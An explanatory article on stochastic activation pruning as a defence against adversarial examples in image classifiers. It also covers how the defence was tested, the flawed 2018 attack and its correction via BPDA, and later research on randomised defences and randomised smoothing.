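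The activation's original size cancels out. In the example, where S/r is 2.5, a fifth activation of 0.001 would survive about once in 2,500 passes and would then be scaled up about 2,500 times, to 2.5. No survivor can be smaller than S/r, because the divisor is never larger than r·pⱼ.

### Expected activations and expected outputs

Dividing by the chance of survival keeps each activation the same on average. If qⱼ is that chance, the expected value after pruning is

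$$q_j\cdot\frac{h_j}{q_j}+(1-q_j)\cdot 0=h_j$$

The activation of 4, for example, becomes 4.60 in 87% of passes and 0 in the rest, so its average is still 4. Dhillon and colleagues pointed out that if the whole network were linear, pruning would also leave its expected output unchanged.

But a neural network applies a nonlinear function after each linear step, and averaging the outputs of a nonlinear function generally gives a different result from applying it to the average input. The networks in these experiments used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a unit in the next layer takes the smallest activation in the example, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU. Without pruning, it computes 1 − 2 = −1 and outputs 0. With pruning, the activation is 2.91 in 34.4% of passes, so the unit outputs 0.91 in those passes and 0 in the rest, for an average of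 0.31. Noise that leaves a ReLU's average input unchanged can raise its average output but never lower it, and later layers take the changed values as input. Averaging over any number of passes therefore does not recover the original network.

More draws make the difference smaller. With r = 40 in the example, the smallest activation would survive 98.5% of the time and become 1.015, so the layer would hardly change. Dhillon and colleagues described a trade-off in which many draws preserve accuracy but leave little randomness, while few draws give the network "more freedom to deceive the adversary" but make it less accurate.

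They expressed the number of draws as a percentage of the number of activations in the layer and settled on 100%, a version they called SAP-100. Some activations are drawn more than once, so not all of them survive. In a wide layer, about 63% survive on average if they are all the same size, and fewer survive if their sizes differ, because the large ones are drawn more often.

### How it differs from dropout

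Dropout, a common training technique, also sets activations to zero at random and enlarges the rest, but it gives every activation the same chance of being kept. To keep 2.56 of the example's four activations on average, dropout would keep each one with 64% probability. If kept, they would become 6.24, 4.68, 3.12 and 1.56 respectively.

Dropout adds more noise than SAP for the same number of zeros. The variances of its four outputs add up to 16.8, compared with 9.9 for SAP, because dropout removes the largest activation in 36% of passes and SAP does so in 13%. Dhillon and colleagues wrote that SAP can work on a network trained without it because it tends to keep large activations. They also wrote that SAP preserves the original network's accuracy, although SAP-100 lowered it by 6.5 percentage points in their tests.

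### The game-theoretic argument

Dhillon and colleagues took the idea of random pruning from game theory. They described a contest in which the defender chooses a random rule π for altering the network, and the attacker chooses a rule ρ for altering the image:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi,\;\delta\sim\rho}\big[L(M_p(\theta),\,x+\delta,\,y)\big]$$

Here M_p(θ) is the network after a particular random pruning p. This is a zero-sum game, since whatever one side gains the other loses. The paper states that the optimal strategies in such games are in general random, or "mixed", and presents SAP as a mixed strategy.

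The zero-sum description is reasonable, and the order of moves suits a white-box attacker, who knows the defender's rule but not the random draws.

A random strategy can help a defender. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Half the inputs are in the class "minus", all at 0. The other half are in the class "plus", split evenly between −1 and +1. The attacker may move any input by up to 1. One classifier answers "plus" only below −1/2, and another only above +1/2.

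Either classifier on its own gets every input wrong under attack, because the attacker moves the "plus" inputs to 0 and the "minus" inputs to whichever side the classifier calls "plus". But if the defender flips a coin to choose the classifier after the attacker has moved the inputs, only one of the two will misclassify a given "minus" input. The attack on those inputs then works half the time, and the overall error rate falls from 1 to 3/4.

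The best-known theorems about optimal mixed strategies do not automatically cover image classifiers, because both sides have infinitely many moves. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) noted that the classical results of Nash and Sion do not apply to the game they studied, but proved that a randomised classifier could outperform any deterministic one in it. Meunier and colleagues pointed out that such findings depend on the kind of attacker assumed. They proved more generally that a game with a bounded loss always has approximately optimal mixed strategies. This result covers the error rate, which is bounded, but not the cross-entropy loss that Dhillon and colleagues used for their attacks, which can grow without limit.

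This theory does not show that SAP is a good random strategy. In the coin-flip example, a defender who picked the first classifier 90% of the time would also be using a mixed strategy, but the attacker would target that classifier and the error rate would be 0.95. To get the theoretical benefit, a defender has to search for a good mixture, and Meunier and colleagues developed optimisation algorithms for this purpose. SAP instead sets its probabilities by the size of the activations, without considering what an attacker would do, and the defender chooses only the number of draws. Even a random strategy designed with the theory in mind can fail. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that randomised ensembles were more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network.

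### Averaged predictions

The game-theoretic argument also assumes that the defender draws one version of the network and uses its output. In the experiments, Dhillon and colleagues instead averaged the outputs of several passes, each with a fresh random pruning, but did not state how many passes they used.

Averaging makes the predictions steadier. If the network's probability for the correct class varies between passes with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 100 passes has a standard deviation of 0.03. A pruned network can therefore be much more accurate after averaging than in a single pass, though averaging takes more computation for each image.

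But averaging also removes most of the randomness that the argument depends on. With enough passes, an image gets practically the same answer every time, so the attacker no longer has to guess which network will respond. In the coin-flip example, the two classifiers compute the scores −x − 1/2 and x − 1/2, and answer "plus" if the score is positive. The average of the two scores is always −1/2, so a defender who averages them always answers "minus". The error rate under attack is then 1/2, which is lower than the 3/4 for the coin flip, but the classifier ignores its input and involves no chance. Averaging may make a network more or less robust, and we can't tell which from the argument for unpredictable strategies.

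### Single-step attacks on CIFAR-10

Dhillon and colleagues tested SAP on a 20-layer ResNet that classified 89.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and applied the pruning after each ReLU. Most of their tests used FGSM. Because the gradient of the pruned network changes from one pass to the next, the attack averaged it over m random prunings:

$$x'=x+\lambda\cdot\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(M_{p_i}(\theta),\,x,\,y)\Big)$$

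The budget λ is on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. If the loss is close to linear within the budget, the sign of the true average gradient gives the perturbation that raises the expected loss most. Using the average gradient in this way is an example of expectation over transformation (EOT), the usual way to attack a randomised defence.

If the gradient is noisy, the attack needs to average it over many prunings. Suppose one pixel's gradient averages +1 but varies between prunings with a standard deviation of 10, following a bell curve. A single pruning gives the wrong sign 46% of the time. Averaging over ten prunings reduces that to 38%, over 100 to 16%, and over 1,000 to about 0.1%.

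Compared with the unpruned network, SAP-100 (m = 100) raised accuracy under attack from 66.3% to 78.5% at a budget of 1, from 56.4% to 72.7% at 2, and by 12.8 percentage points at 4. But it lowered accuracy under attack by 5.2 points at a budget of 16, and accuracy on clean images fell to 83.3%. Dhillon and colleagues chose this setting because it did best among those they compared under this attack, so a different attack might have favoured another setting.

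They then varied the number of prunings used in the attack and found that using more lowered accuracy further. The results with 100 prunings therefore overstate SAP-100's robustness, even to a single-step attack. When the attack used 1,000 prunings, SAP-100 was still more accurate than the unpruned network at budgets of 1 and 2. They did not claim an advantage at a budget of 4, where SAP-100 had led by 12.8 points when the attack used 100 prunings.

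Computing one gradient for each of 512 images took about 20 seconds on eight graphics processors, so averaging over 100 prunings took about 0.6 hours and averaging over 1,000 took about six hours. At that rate, attacking all 10,000 test images with 1,000 prunings would take four and a half days.

### Iterative attacks on CIFAR-10

The published SAP paper includes an iterative attack as well as single-step ones, although Athalye and colleagues wrote that its evaluation used only single-step attacks. The iterative attack moved each pixel by 1 at every step and took as many steps as the budget allowed. Against the pruned network, it averaged the gradient over ten prunings at each step, so at a budget of 4 it used 40 gradients per image. Dhillon and colleagues also computed perturbations on the unpruned network and tried them on the pruned one. The table gives the accuracy in each case.

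| Budget | Unpruned network | SAP-100, attack computed on SAP-100 | SAP-100, attack computed on the unpruned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

The pruned network appears very robust in the third column, where the attack at a budget of 4 lowered its accuracy only 6.6 points below the clean level, compared with 58.8 points for the unpruned network. But perturbations that ignored the pruning lowered the pruned network's accuracy by 32.5 points.

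Dhillon and colleagues wrote that the attack computed on the unpruned network did more damage because SAP makes the network random, and iterative attacks on it are "much more expensive to compute and noisier" than attacks on an unpruned network.

The single-step results directly test the effect of noise. At a budget of 1, the iterative attack takes only one step, so it and the single-step attack differ only in the number of prunings. Accuracy was 82.0% with ten prunings and 78.5% with 100. At a budget of 2, accuracy was 80.2% after two steps with ten prunings each and 72.7% after one step with 100 prunings. On the unpruned network, taking two steps instead of one lowered accuracy from 56.4% to 50.1%.

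Accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so at a budget of 4 the pruned network's robust accuracy was at most 50.8%, not 76.7%. This is still 19.8 points above the unpruned network's figure, but the comparison favours SAP because the attacker used the unpruned network's own gradient to attack that network and another network's gradient to attack SAP-100.

### Combination with adversarial training

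Dhillon and colleagues also added SAP to an adversarially trained network of the same design. They had perturbed a fifth of its training images with a budget of 2, computing the perturbations on the network from one epoch earlier. Adversarial training reduced its accuracy on clean images from 89.8% to 75.0%. Under single-step attack, its accuracy fell slowly, to 72.9%, 70.9% and 67.5% at budgets of 1, 2 and 4.

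Adding SAP-100 to the adversarially trained network lowered clean accuracy by another 0.9 points. It made almost no difference at budgets of 1 to 4, where SAP had raised the ordinary network's accuracy by 12 to 16 points. At budgets of 16 and 32, it raised accuracy by 7.8 and 7.9 points, although SAP had lowered the ordinary network's accuracy at 16. The gains therefore do not simply add up, though Dhillon and colleagues concluded that the two methods have "additive benefits".

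Under the single-step attack, SAP alone was more accurate than the adversarially trained network at budgets of 1 (78.5% against 72.9%) and 2 (72.7% against 70.9%). That ranking depends on the attack, though. At a budget of 2, perturbations computed in two steps on the unpruned network reduced SAP-100's accuracy to 67.0%.

### Calibration

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The unpruned network was well calibrated only at a budget of zero. The pruned network, the adversarially trained network and the combination of the two all stayed close to good calibration at budgets up to 4, and the combination was the best calibrated at larger budgets.

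Part of SAP's improvement may come from averaging the predictions. If one pass gives 99% to "cat" and another gives 99% to "dog", the average is about 50% for each, so disagreement between passes lowers the network's confidence. The results also apply only to the attack tested, FGSM with sampled gradients. A stronger attack could make the network confidently wrong more often.

### Atari games

Dhillon and colleagues tested whether SAP helps outside image classification by applying it to programs trained by reinforcement learning to play Atari games. Such a program takes the screen image as input, estimates the long-term reward from each possible move and picks the move with the highest estimate. An attacker can alter the screen's pixels to make the program choose a bad move. The table shows how SAP-100 changed each program's reward compared with the original program's under the same conditions.

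| Game | No attack | Budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | −12.2% | +10.4% |
| Asterix | −33.4% | +13.3% |
| BankHeist | −59.2% | +131.7% |
| BattleZone | −65.8% | −22.0% |
| BeamRider | −15.8% | +164.5% |
| Bowling | −4.5% | +3,425.9% |

At larger budgets, SAP raised the reward in every reported case. But without an attack, it lowered the reward in every game, and by more than half in BankHeist and BattleZone. These losses are much larger than the 6.5-point drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10.

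Large percentage gains can also reflect a low starting point. If an attack cuts a program's reward from 50 points to 1, a pruned program that scores 35 under attack has improved by 3,400%, but it still plays worse than the original did without an attack. Dhillon and colleagues gave relative changes because reward units in the games are arbitrary. The table omits the original rewards and any measure of how much they varied between games, so readers can tell that SAP usually helped under this attack but not how well the defended programs played.

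### Dropout and other kinds of noise

Dhillon and colleagues first tried dropout, another source of randomness, and found that it gave no additional robustness. They applied it at test time to an ordinary network trained without dropout, and they also tested networks trained with dropout, both with and without it at test time. This suggests that randomness alone does not make a network robust. The researchers suspected that training with dropout makes a network behave in much the same way whichever activations are missing. That could explain the results for the networks trained with dropout, but not for the ordinary network.

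They also tested six other changes to the trained network:

- adding random noise to the weights
- multiplying the weights by random factors that average 1
- removing the smallest weights, with no randomness
- removing weights at random by the same sampling rule as SAP
- adding random noise to the activations
- multiplying the activations by random factors that average 1

Most of them performed much like the unpruned network or did worse under attack, and none matched SAP. Randomly removing weights came closest, with slightly higher accuracy at small budgets.

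The last method on the list is the most informative comparison because, like SAP, it multiplies each activation by a random factor that averages 1. That method failed using factors drawn from a bell curve with the same spread for every activation. In SAP, the factor is either 0 or 1/qⱼ, where qⱼ is the activation's chance of survival, and the spread depends on the activation's size. In the worked example, the factor has a standard deviation of 0.39 for the largest activation and 1.38 for the smallest. SAP's apparent advantage must therefore come from how it distributes the noise across activations or from the form of the noise, not simply from having noise.

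The game-theoretic argument cannot explain the difference either, because all five random methods on the list are also mixed strategies. Dhillon and colleagues said they did not know why SAP worked when the others failed, and left the question for future research.

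## How was stochastic activation pruning broken, and why did it take two attempts?

Athalye and colleagues published the first attack on SAP in 2018 and reported that it cut a defended network's accuracy to 0%. Guneet Dhillon, the first author of the SAP paper, and Nicholas Carlini, one of the attackers, corrected this result in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). They found that the 2018 test had used a weakened copy of the defence, and that properly applied SAP resisted the same attack. They then used a different attack to cut the network's accuracy to 0.1%.

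### Expectation over transformation

An attacker does not know which activations SAP will drop, but can look for a perturbation that raises the loss on average. Expectation over transformation (EOT) does this by averaging gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(\theta,t(x),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x L(\theta,t(x),y)\big]\approx\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(\theta,t_i(x),y)$$

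Here t is a random change to the image, such as resizing it, and T is the distribution the defence draws it from. The attacker wants the gradient of the average loss, which equals the average of the gradients. The last expression estimates this from k random draws. Athalye and three other researchers introduced the method in 2017. For defences such as SAP, whose randomness is inside the network, Athalye and colleagues averaged over random versions of the network instead of the image.

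The gradient from a single pass describes a randomly pruned network that will probably never occur again. In the previous section's example, a layer had activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and SAP made four draws. If a pass drops the 2, the gradient omits any effect that pixels have through that activation. If the 1 survives, SAP multiplies it by 2.91, and the gradient can overstate that activation's influence by the same factor.

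These errors compound from layer to layer. If every activation survives 63% of the time, a particular path through ten layers stays intact in about 1% of passes. Its contribution to the gradient is about 100 times too large in those passes and zero in the rest. A network has many such paths, so some of the noise cancels out, but the gradient from a single draw can still have the wrong sign for many pixels.

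### The 2018 attack

Athalye and colleagues attacked SAP with PGD, summing ten gradients at each step, each computed with a fresh random pruning. They reported that ten were enough to give a useful gradient. Across all the defences they studied, they ran attacks for between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how many each needed to converge.

An attack with many small steps can make up for noisy gradients. In an earlier example, a pixel's gradient still had the wrong sign 38% of the time after averaging over ten prunings. Four steps of a quarter of the budget each would move that pixel, on average, only about a quarter of the way to the correct edge of the budget. With steps of a hundredth of the budget, the pixel would drift to that edge in about 400 steps and then stay close to it. This assumes that the gradients are right on average and that the average gradient keeps the same sign as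 the image changes.

The researchers also had to fix a numerical problem. Gradients exploded because the computation divided by numbers very close to zero. Such numbers can arise because SAP divides each surviving activation by its chance of survival, 1 − (1 − pⱼ)^r, and the derivative of a quotient has the square of the divisor in its denominator. If pⱼ is one in a million and r is 4, the chance of survival is 4 × 10⁻⁶ and its square is 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹. Computing 1 − pⱼ in 32-bit arithmetic can introduce an error of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is more than a thousand times larger than that square.

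With both techniques, Athalye and colleagues reported an accuracy of 9% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. Accuracy is ambiguous for a random classifier, since the same image can get different answers on different passes. They also used a stricter test, in which an attack succeeds only if the network misclassifies the image ten times out of ten. Under this test, accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10%.

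These results were very different from those in the SAP paper. A budget of 0.015 is about 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. At a budget of 4, the iterative attack by Dhillon and colleagues left SAP with 76.7% accuracy, even though it also averaged over ten prunings at each step.

### Disagreement over the original tests

The 5 March 2018 version of the SAP paper includes the iterative attack, although Athalye and colleagues claimed that the paper tested only single-step attacks. They added that a gradient from one sample of the randomness is ineffective against a randomised network, but Dhillon and colleagues had averaged over as many as 1,000 prunings.

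Athalye and colleagues first released their paper in February 2018, so their criticism of single-step testing may have been aimed at an earlier draft. But they kept it in the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July and in a revision dated 31 July. They were still right that the original tests were too weak. The iterative attack used only 40 gradients per image at a budget of 4, whereas even 100 steps with ten prunings each require 1,000.

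Dhillon and colleagues kept the attack short because, at the speed they reported, attacking 512 images for 10,000 steps with ten prunings each would have taken about 23 days. Athalye and colleagues argued that a long attack time should not count in a defence's favour. In their view, if one defence takes ten seconds to attack and another takes one, but both fail equally often, the first is no more robust.

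### The flaw in the copy

Athalye and colleagues had written their own version of SAP, and Dhillon and Carlini found that it used a single pass through the network, whereas the SAP paper averages predictions over several passes. A single pass is less accurate on clean images, so Athalye and colleagues compensated by setting the number of draws in each layer to 200% of the number of activations, rather than the 100% prescribed for SAP-100.

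Doubling the draws removes much of the randomness that was supposed to hinder the attacker. In the example layer, going from four draws to eight raises the smallest activation's chance of survival from 34% to 57%, and the largest one's from 87% to 98%. The sum of the four outputs' variances falls from 9.9 to 2.4, a drop of about three-quarters.

The table compares the 2018 test with the iterative test in the SAP paper.

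| | Dhillon and colleagues | Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 20-layer ResNet | Wide ResNet |
| Accuracy without SAP or attack | 89.8% | 95% |
| Draws, as a share of activations | 100% | 200% |
| Prediction | Average of several passes | One pass |
| Prunings per attack step | 10 | 10 |
| Attack steps | 4 | 100 to 10,000 across all defences |
| Budget, 0 to 1 scale | 0.016 | 0.015 |
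| Accuracy under attack | 76.7% | 9% |

The two accuracies don't show how much of the drop came from the longer attack and how much from the weaker defence, because too many things differ between the two tests.

The stricter ten-out-of-ten test could not replace the missing average, because the network can be wrong in every pass and still be right when its predictions are averaged. Suppose the correct class gets 45% probability in every pass, while the remaining 55% goes to one wrong class in five passes and to a second in the other five. Every pass is wrong, but the average gives 45% to the correct class and 27.5% to each wrong one.

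The omission was easy to make because Dhillon and colleagues mentioned the averaging in only one sentence, before describing their experiments. They had linked to sample code, but Athalye and colleagues did not count SAP among the four defences with complete source code available. Athalye and colleagues had also found similar robustness at several levels of pruning, which may have made the exact number of draws seem unimportant.

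In the slides for their conference talk, Athalye and colleagues asked, "Did we get it right?" They answered that they had reproduced the original claims under the original, weak attacks and had shown their results to the defences' authors. They acknowledged that they might still be wrong, but noted that their code was public. Reproducing the original claims could easily miss a flaw of this kind, since a weakened defence may do as well as the real one under a weak attack. The public code was more useful because it included their copy of SAP as well as the attack, so others could compare the copy with the published method. Dhillon and Carlini took the episode as an argument for releasing code.

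### The old attack on the corrected defence

Dhillon and Carlini restored the prescribed number of draws and averaged the predictions over 100 passes. They then reran the 2018 attack, this time aiming for a particular wrong class. It succeeded less than half the time, even after 10,000 steps.

A targeted attack fails if the network gives any answer other than the chosen one, so some of the failures may still have been misclassifications, and accuracy was not necessarily above 50%. But the result was much weaker than the near-total success reported in 2018. It left the 2018 paper's conclusion about SAP without support, because that paper had attacked a weaker version of the defence.

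Dhillon and Carlini tested whether the 2018 attack had failed on the corrected network for some reason other than SAP's robustness. They computed perturbations on the unpruned network and applied them to the pruned one, where they succeeded 70% of the time. A white-box attacker who takes the defence into account should do at least as well as one who ignores it. The 2018 attack had therefore failed because of gradient masking, since the corrected network still had adversarial examples that the attack did not find.

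The SAP paper already contained the same warning sign. At a budget of 4, accuracy was 50.8% under perturbations computed on the unpruned network but 76.7% under those computed on SAP-100 itself. Dhillon and colleagues attributed this gap to noise, which may explain why the attack computed on SAP-100 was weaker but is no reason to credit SAP with the higher accuracy.

Even 50.8% may have been too high. Athalye and colleagues recommended running several attacks and counting an image as robust only if it survives all of them. Some images that survived perturbations from the unpruned network may have failed under perturbations from the pruned one, and counting those failures too would have lowered the accuracy further.

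### Why averaging may not be enough

Noise alone does not easily explain why the attack still failed after 10,000 steps, since a long attack averages out much of it. Another possible cause is that EOT moves the gradient inside the average, which is valid only if the distribution of random draws doesn't depend on the image. In SAP it does, because the image determines the activations, which determine their chances of being drawn.

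If s is the set of activations that survive and P_x is its distribution for image x, the correct gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_x}\big[L(s,x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_x}\big[\nabla_x L(s,x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_x}\big[L(s,x)\,\nabla_x\log P_x(s)\big]$$

Averaging gradients over random prunings estimates only the first term. The second term reflects how a change in the image changes the probability of each set of activations being kept.

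A single positive activation shows how large the error can be. SAP leaves an activation h unchanged on average, so if h rises by a small amount, its expected value after pruning rises by the same amount and the correct slope is 1. But suppose the attacker computes the slope separately for each pruning and averages the results. With q as the chance of survival, and q′ as the rate at which q changes with h, the average is

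$$q\cdot\frac{d}{dh}\left(\frac{h}{q}\right)=1-\frac{h\,q'}{q}$$

The table applies this formula to the example layer with four draws.

| Activation | Correct slope | Average over prunings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 |

For a very small activation, the average of gradients from fixed prunings is close to zero. When a small activation survives pruning, SAP scales it up to about the same size whatever its original value, so a slight increase in the original barely changes the value passed on. The increase mainly makes the activation more likely to survive, and the average misses that effect however many prunings it includes.

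In the example, an attacker can avoid this bias by treating the divisor q as a constant. The slope is then 1/q when the activation survives and 0 when it doesn't, which averages to 1 but is very noisy if q is small. A real network also has nonlinear layers after each pruning step, so we can't tell from the example how much of the 2018 attack's failure came from bias and how much from noise.

### Backward pass differentiable approximation

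Dhillon and Carlini overcame the masking with a technique from the 2018 paper, the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A program computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the network on the image and records each layer's result, and the backward pass uses those results to work out how the loss depends on each pixel. BPDA runs the real defence on the forward pass but replaces the part that masks the gradient with a smoother function on the backward pass.

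Athalye and colleagues developed BPDA mainly for defences with no usable derivative. For example, a defence might round every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. But rounding changes a pixel only slightly, so the attacker can treat it on the backward pass as if it did nothing. If g is the rounding step, f is the rest of the network and x̂ is the current image, the approximation is

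$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

The attacker rounds the image, computes the network's ordinary gradient at the rounded image, and uses that gradient to change the original. The same idea works for a layer inside the network if the attacker can find a smooth function that behaves similarly to that layer.

Athalye and colleagues had used BPDA where gradients were missing or incorrect, and EOT where they were random, as in SAP. But they had also found numerical instability in SAP, and they counted such instability among the causes of incorrect gradients. They noted, too, that BPDA can give a more useful gradient even when a network is differentiable.

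### The repaired attack

Dhillon and Carlini applied BPDA to the pruning. Their attack drops and rescales activations as usual on the forward pass, but ignores the pruning on the backward pass. Suppose the backward pass brings a gradient Gⱼ to the pruned version of activation j. If the attacker treats the divisor as a constant, an ordinary backward pass and BPDA pass on different values:

| Outcome of pruning | Ordinary backward pass | BPDA |
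|---|---|---|
| Activation j survives | Gⱼ/qⱼ | Gⱼ |
| Activation j drops out | 0 | Gⱼ |

BPDA therefore removes both the missing and the inflated gradients, and it avoids dividing by a number close to zero. In the single-activation example, its slope is always 1, which is correct on average and has no noise. That slope is exact only if everything after the pruning is linear, but the example shows why a crude substitute can be better than the derivative of the actual computation.

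The forward pass still has to include the pruning. Pruning changes the inputs to later layers, which affects which ReLUs are active and how wrong the final prediction is, and the backward pass uses both. Ignoring the pruning on both passes would amount to attacking the unpruned network, and that method had succeeded 70% of the time. Athalye and colleagues had found with other defences that using the substitute on both passes was much less effective than using it on the backward pass alone, and sometimes did not work at all.

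The repaired attack cut the corrected defence's accuracy to 0.1%, give or take 0.05 percentage points, at a budget of 0.031. At the same budget, Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD examples. The 2018 paper was therefore right about SAP, although its test was faulty. The new figure does not give SAP's accuracy at much smaller budgets, such as 1 and 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, where it had looked best in the original tests. However, those earlier results are weak evidence of robustness, because SAP's advantage there also came from attacks that used the pruned network's own gradients.

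Dhillon and Carlini warned against using BPDA routinely because it often makes attacks worse. When a layer's gradient is accurate, replacing it discards information about how that layer responds to the image. Even where BPDA helps, the attack may need more steps, because they don't follow the exact gradient. An attack's failure with BPDA is therefore no stronger evidence of robustness than its failure without it.

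## Can randomness at test time make a classifier more robust?

SAP may have failed because of how it chose which activations to drop, or because random changes at test time are a poor way to protect any classifier. Later research gives reasons to doubt most random defences. The main exception is randomised smoothing, which has a proven guarantee that doesn't depend on the attacker being unable to predict the random changes.

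### Defences with too little randomness

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) asked whether attackers had ever needed EOT, the averaging of gradients over random draws. They reran the published attack code against five defences that other researchers had broken with averaged gradients, this time using a single gradient at each step and, in some cases, more or smaller steps. The table gives the number of gradients per image and the attack's success rate.

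| Defence | With averaging | Without averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 gradients, 100% | 1,000 gradients, 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 gradients, 100% | 200 gradients, 100% |
| SAP | 5,000 gradients, 100% | 500 gradients, 100% |
| Keeping only the largest activations | 100,000 gradients, 100% | 40,000 gradients, 98.4% |
| Detecting attacks with added noise | 4,000 gradients, 100% | 4,000 gradients, 96.1% |

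The fourth defence is not random, but the original attack on it averaged gradients over random points near the image. Gao and colleagues explained that an attack with many steps already averages out a small amount of noise. They concluded that most of these defences had too little randomness to stop even ordinary PGD.

More noise changes the result. Against a network with Gaussian noise (drawn from a bell curve) of standard deviation 0.5 added to its input, an attack using 100 steps with ten gradients per step made the network predict a chosen wrong class on 40.3% of images. Using the same 1,000 gradients in 1,000 steps, one per step, succeeded on 34.8%.

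The supplement to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* describes a 500-step attack on SAP, run on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Cutting the number of prunings per step from ten to one left the attack's success rate at 100%. However, Gao and colleagues used the code and settings of Athalye and colleagues, so they almost certainly attacked the same weakened copy of SAP. The correct version had resisted a longer attack of this kind, so too little randomness explains only the copy's failure, not that of SAP itself.

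### SAP and hierarchical random switching

SAP also did badly when Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, compared it with their own method. Their method divides a network into blocks and trains several versions of each block with different weights. Each pass uses one randomly chosen version of each block. Two blocks with 30 versions each give 900 possible networks, and training makes each of them accurate on its own.

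The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results. The gradient spread is the standard deviation of the gradient across passes, and the defence rate is the share of PGD attacks that failed, averaged over several budgets.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Gradient spread | Defence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.17% | 0 | 29.18% |
| SAP | 79.16% | 0.03 | 29.40% |
| Dropout at a rate of 0.7 | 76.02% | 0.52 | 32.62% |
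| Gaussian noise | 78.04% | 0.64 | 39.92% |
| Random switching, 30 × 30 | 78.69% | 0.80 | 69.70% |

SAP made almost no difference, but Wang and colleagues tested a very mild form of it. They pruned at only one point, between two layers near the end of a small network, whereas Dhillon and colleagues had pruned after every ReLU. Clean accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points, compared with 6.5 in the original experiments.

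The attack succeeded on every image against this form of SAP at a budget of 8/255, which shows that the defence doesn't work, but it was too weak to show that random switching does. PGD took 100 steps of 0.1, although a budget of 8/255 (0.031) gives each pixel a permitted range only 0.063 wide. Each step therefore pushes the pixel all the way to one edge, and its position depends only on the sign of the latest gradient. PGD normally copes with noise by building up a direction over many steps, which it can't do here. Wang and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step and saw no significant gain from using more, but they used the same step size. They also required the attack to produce a particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. The 51.1% success rate they reported against random switching at 8/255 is therefore probably too low.

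### What happens when a network learns to tolerate the randomness

A defender can add more randomness, but an ordinary network then misclassifies many clean images. The usual remedy is to retrain the network on randomly altered images until the alterations no longer change its answers, a property called invariance. Gao and colleagues argued that this removes the protection, because randomness that doesn't affect the network's answers doesn't affect the attacker's search either.

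They illustrated this with inputs that are single numbers. The two classes follow bell curves centred on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier uses the input's sign to choose a class, and the attacker can move the input by up to 1. The defence adds to the input a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Retraining moves the classifier's threshold from 0 to 1 to allow for the shift, and a majority vote over many draws then removes the remaining noise.

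| Classifier | Correct without attack | Share of those still correct under attack | Correct under attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Random shift, after retraining | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Random shift, retraining and majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues measured robustness by the third column, which rises when the defence is added and falls again as clean accuracy recovers. The last column, which follows from their formulas, is the usual measure of robust accuracy, and it does not change at this budget. The random shift raised the share in the third column only by making the classifier wrong more often before any attack. Gao and colleagues likewise argued that such defences appear robust because of the errors they introduce.

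The same trade-off appeared in real networks. One defence applied up to six random transformations, such as blurring and swirling, to photographs in ten classes. After retraining, accuracy on unattacked images was above 90%, but the attack succeeded on nearly every image.

Gaussian noise gave a less clear result. With a standard deviation of 0.25 on CIFAR-10, retraining raised clean accuracy from 14.7% to 77.9%, but it also raised the success rate of an attack aimed at a particular class from 1.1% to 29.5%. Before retraining, the network was barely better than guessing, so its resistance to the attack meant little. But the attack still failed on about 70% of images after retraining, so some of the protection may have been real.

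Gao and colleagues' theorem covers random changes to the input in this simple setting, not to activations. SAP also needs no retraining. But averaging SAP's predictions over many passes recovers accuracy by removing the randomness, as the majority vote does in the example.

### Randomised smoothing

Gaussian noise can give a provable guarantee if the defender uses it to take a vote. In randomised smoothing, the defender makes many copies of an image, adds fresh noise to each, and returns the class that the network chooses most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the image without changing the result. If f is the network and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the smoothed classifier is

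$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

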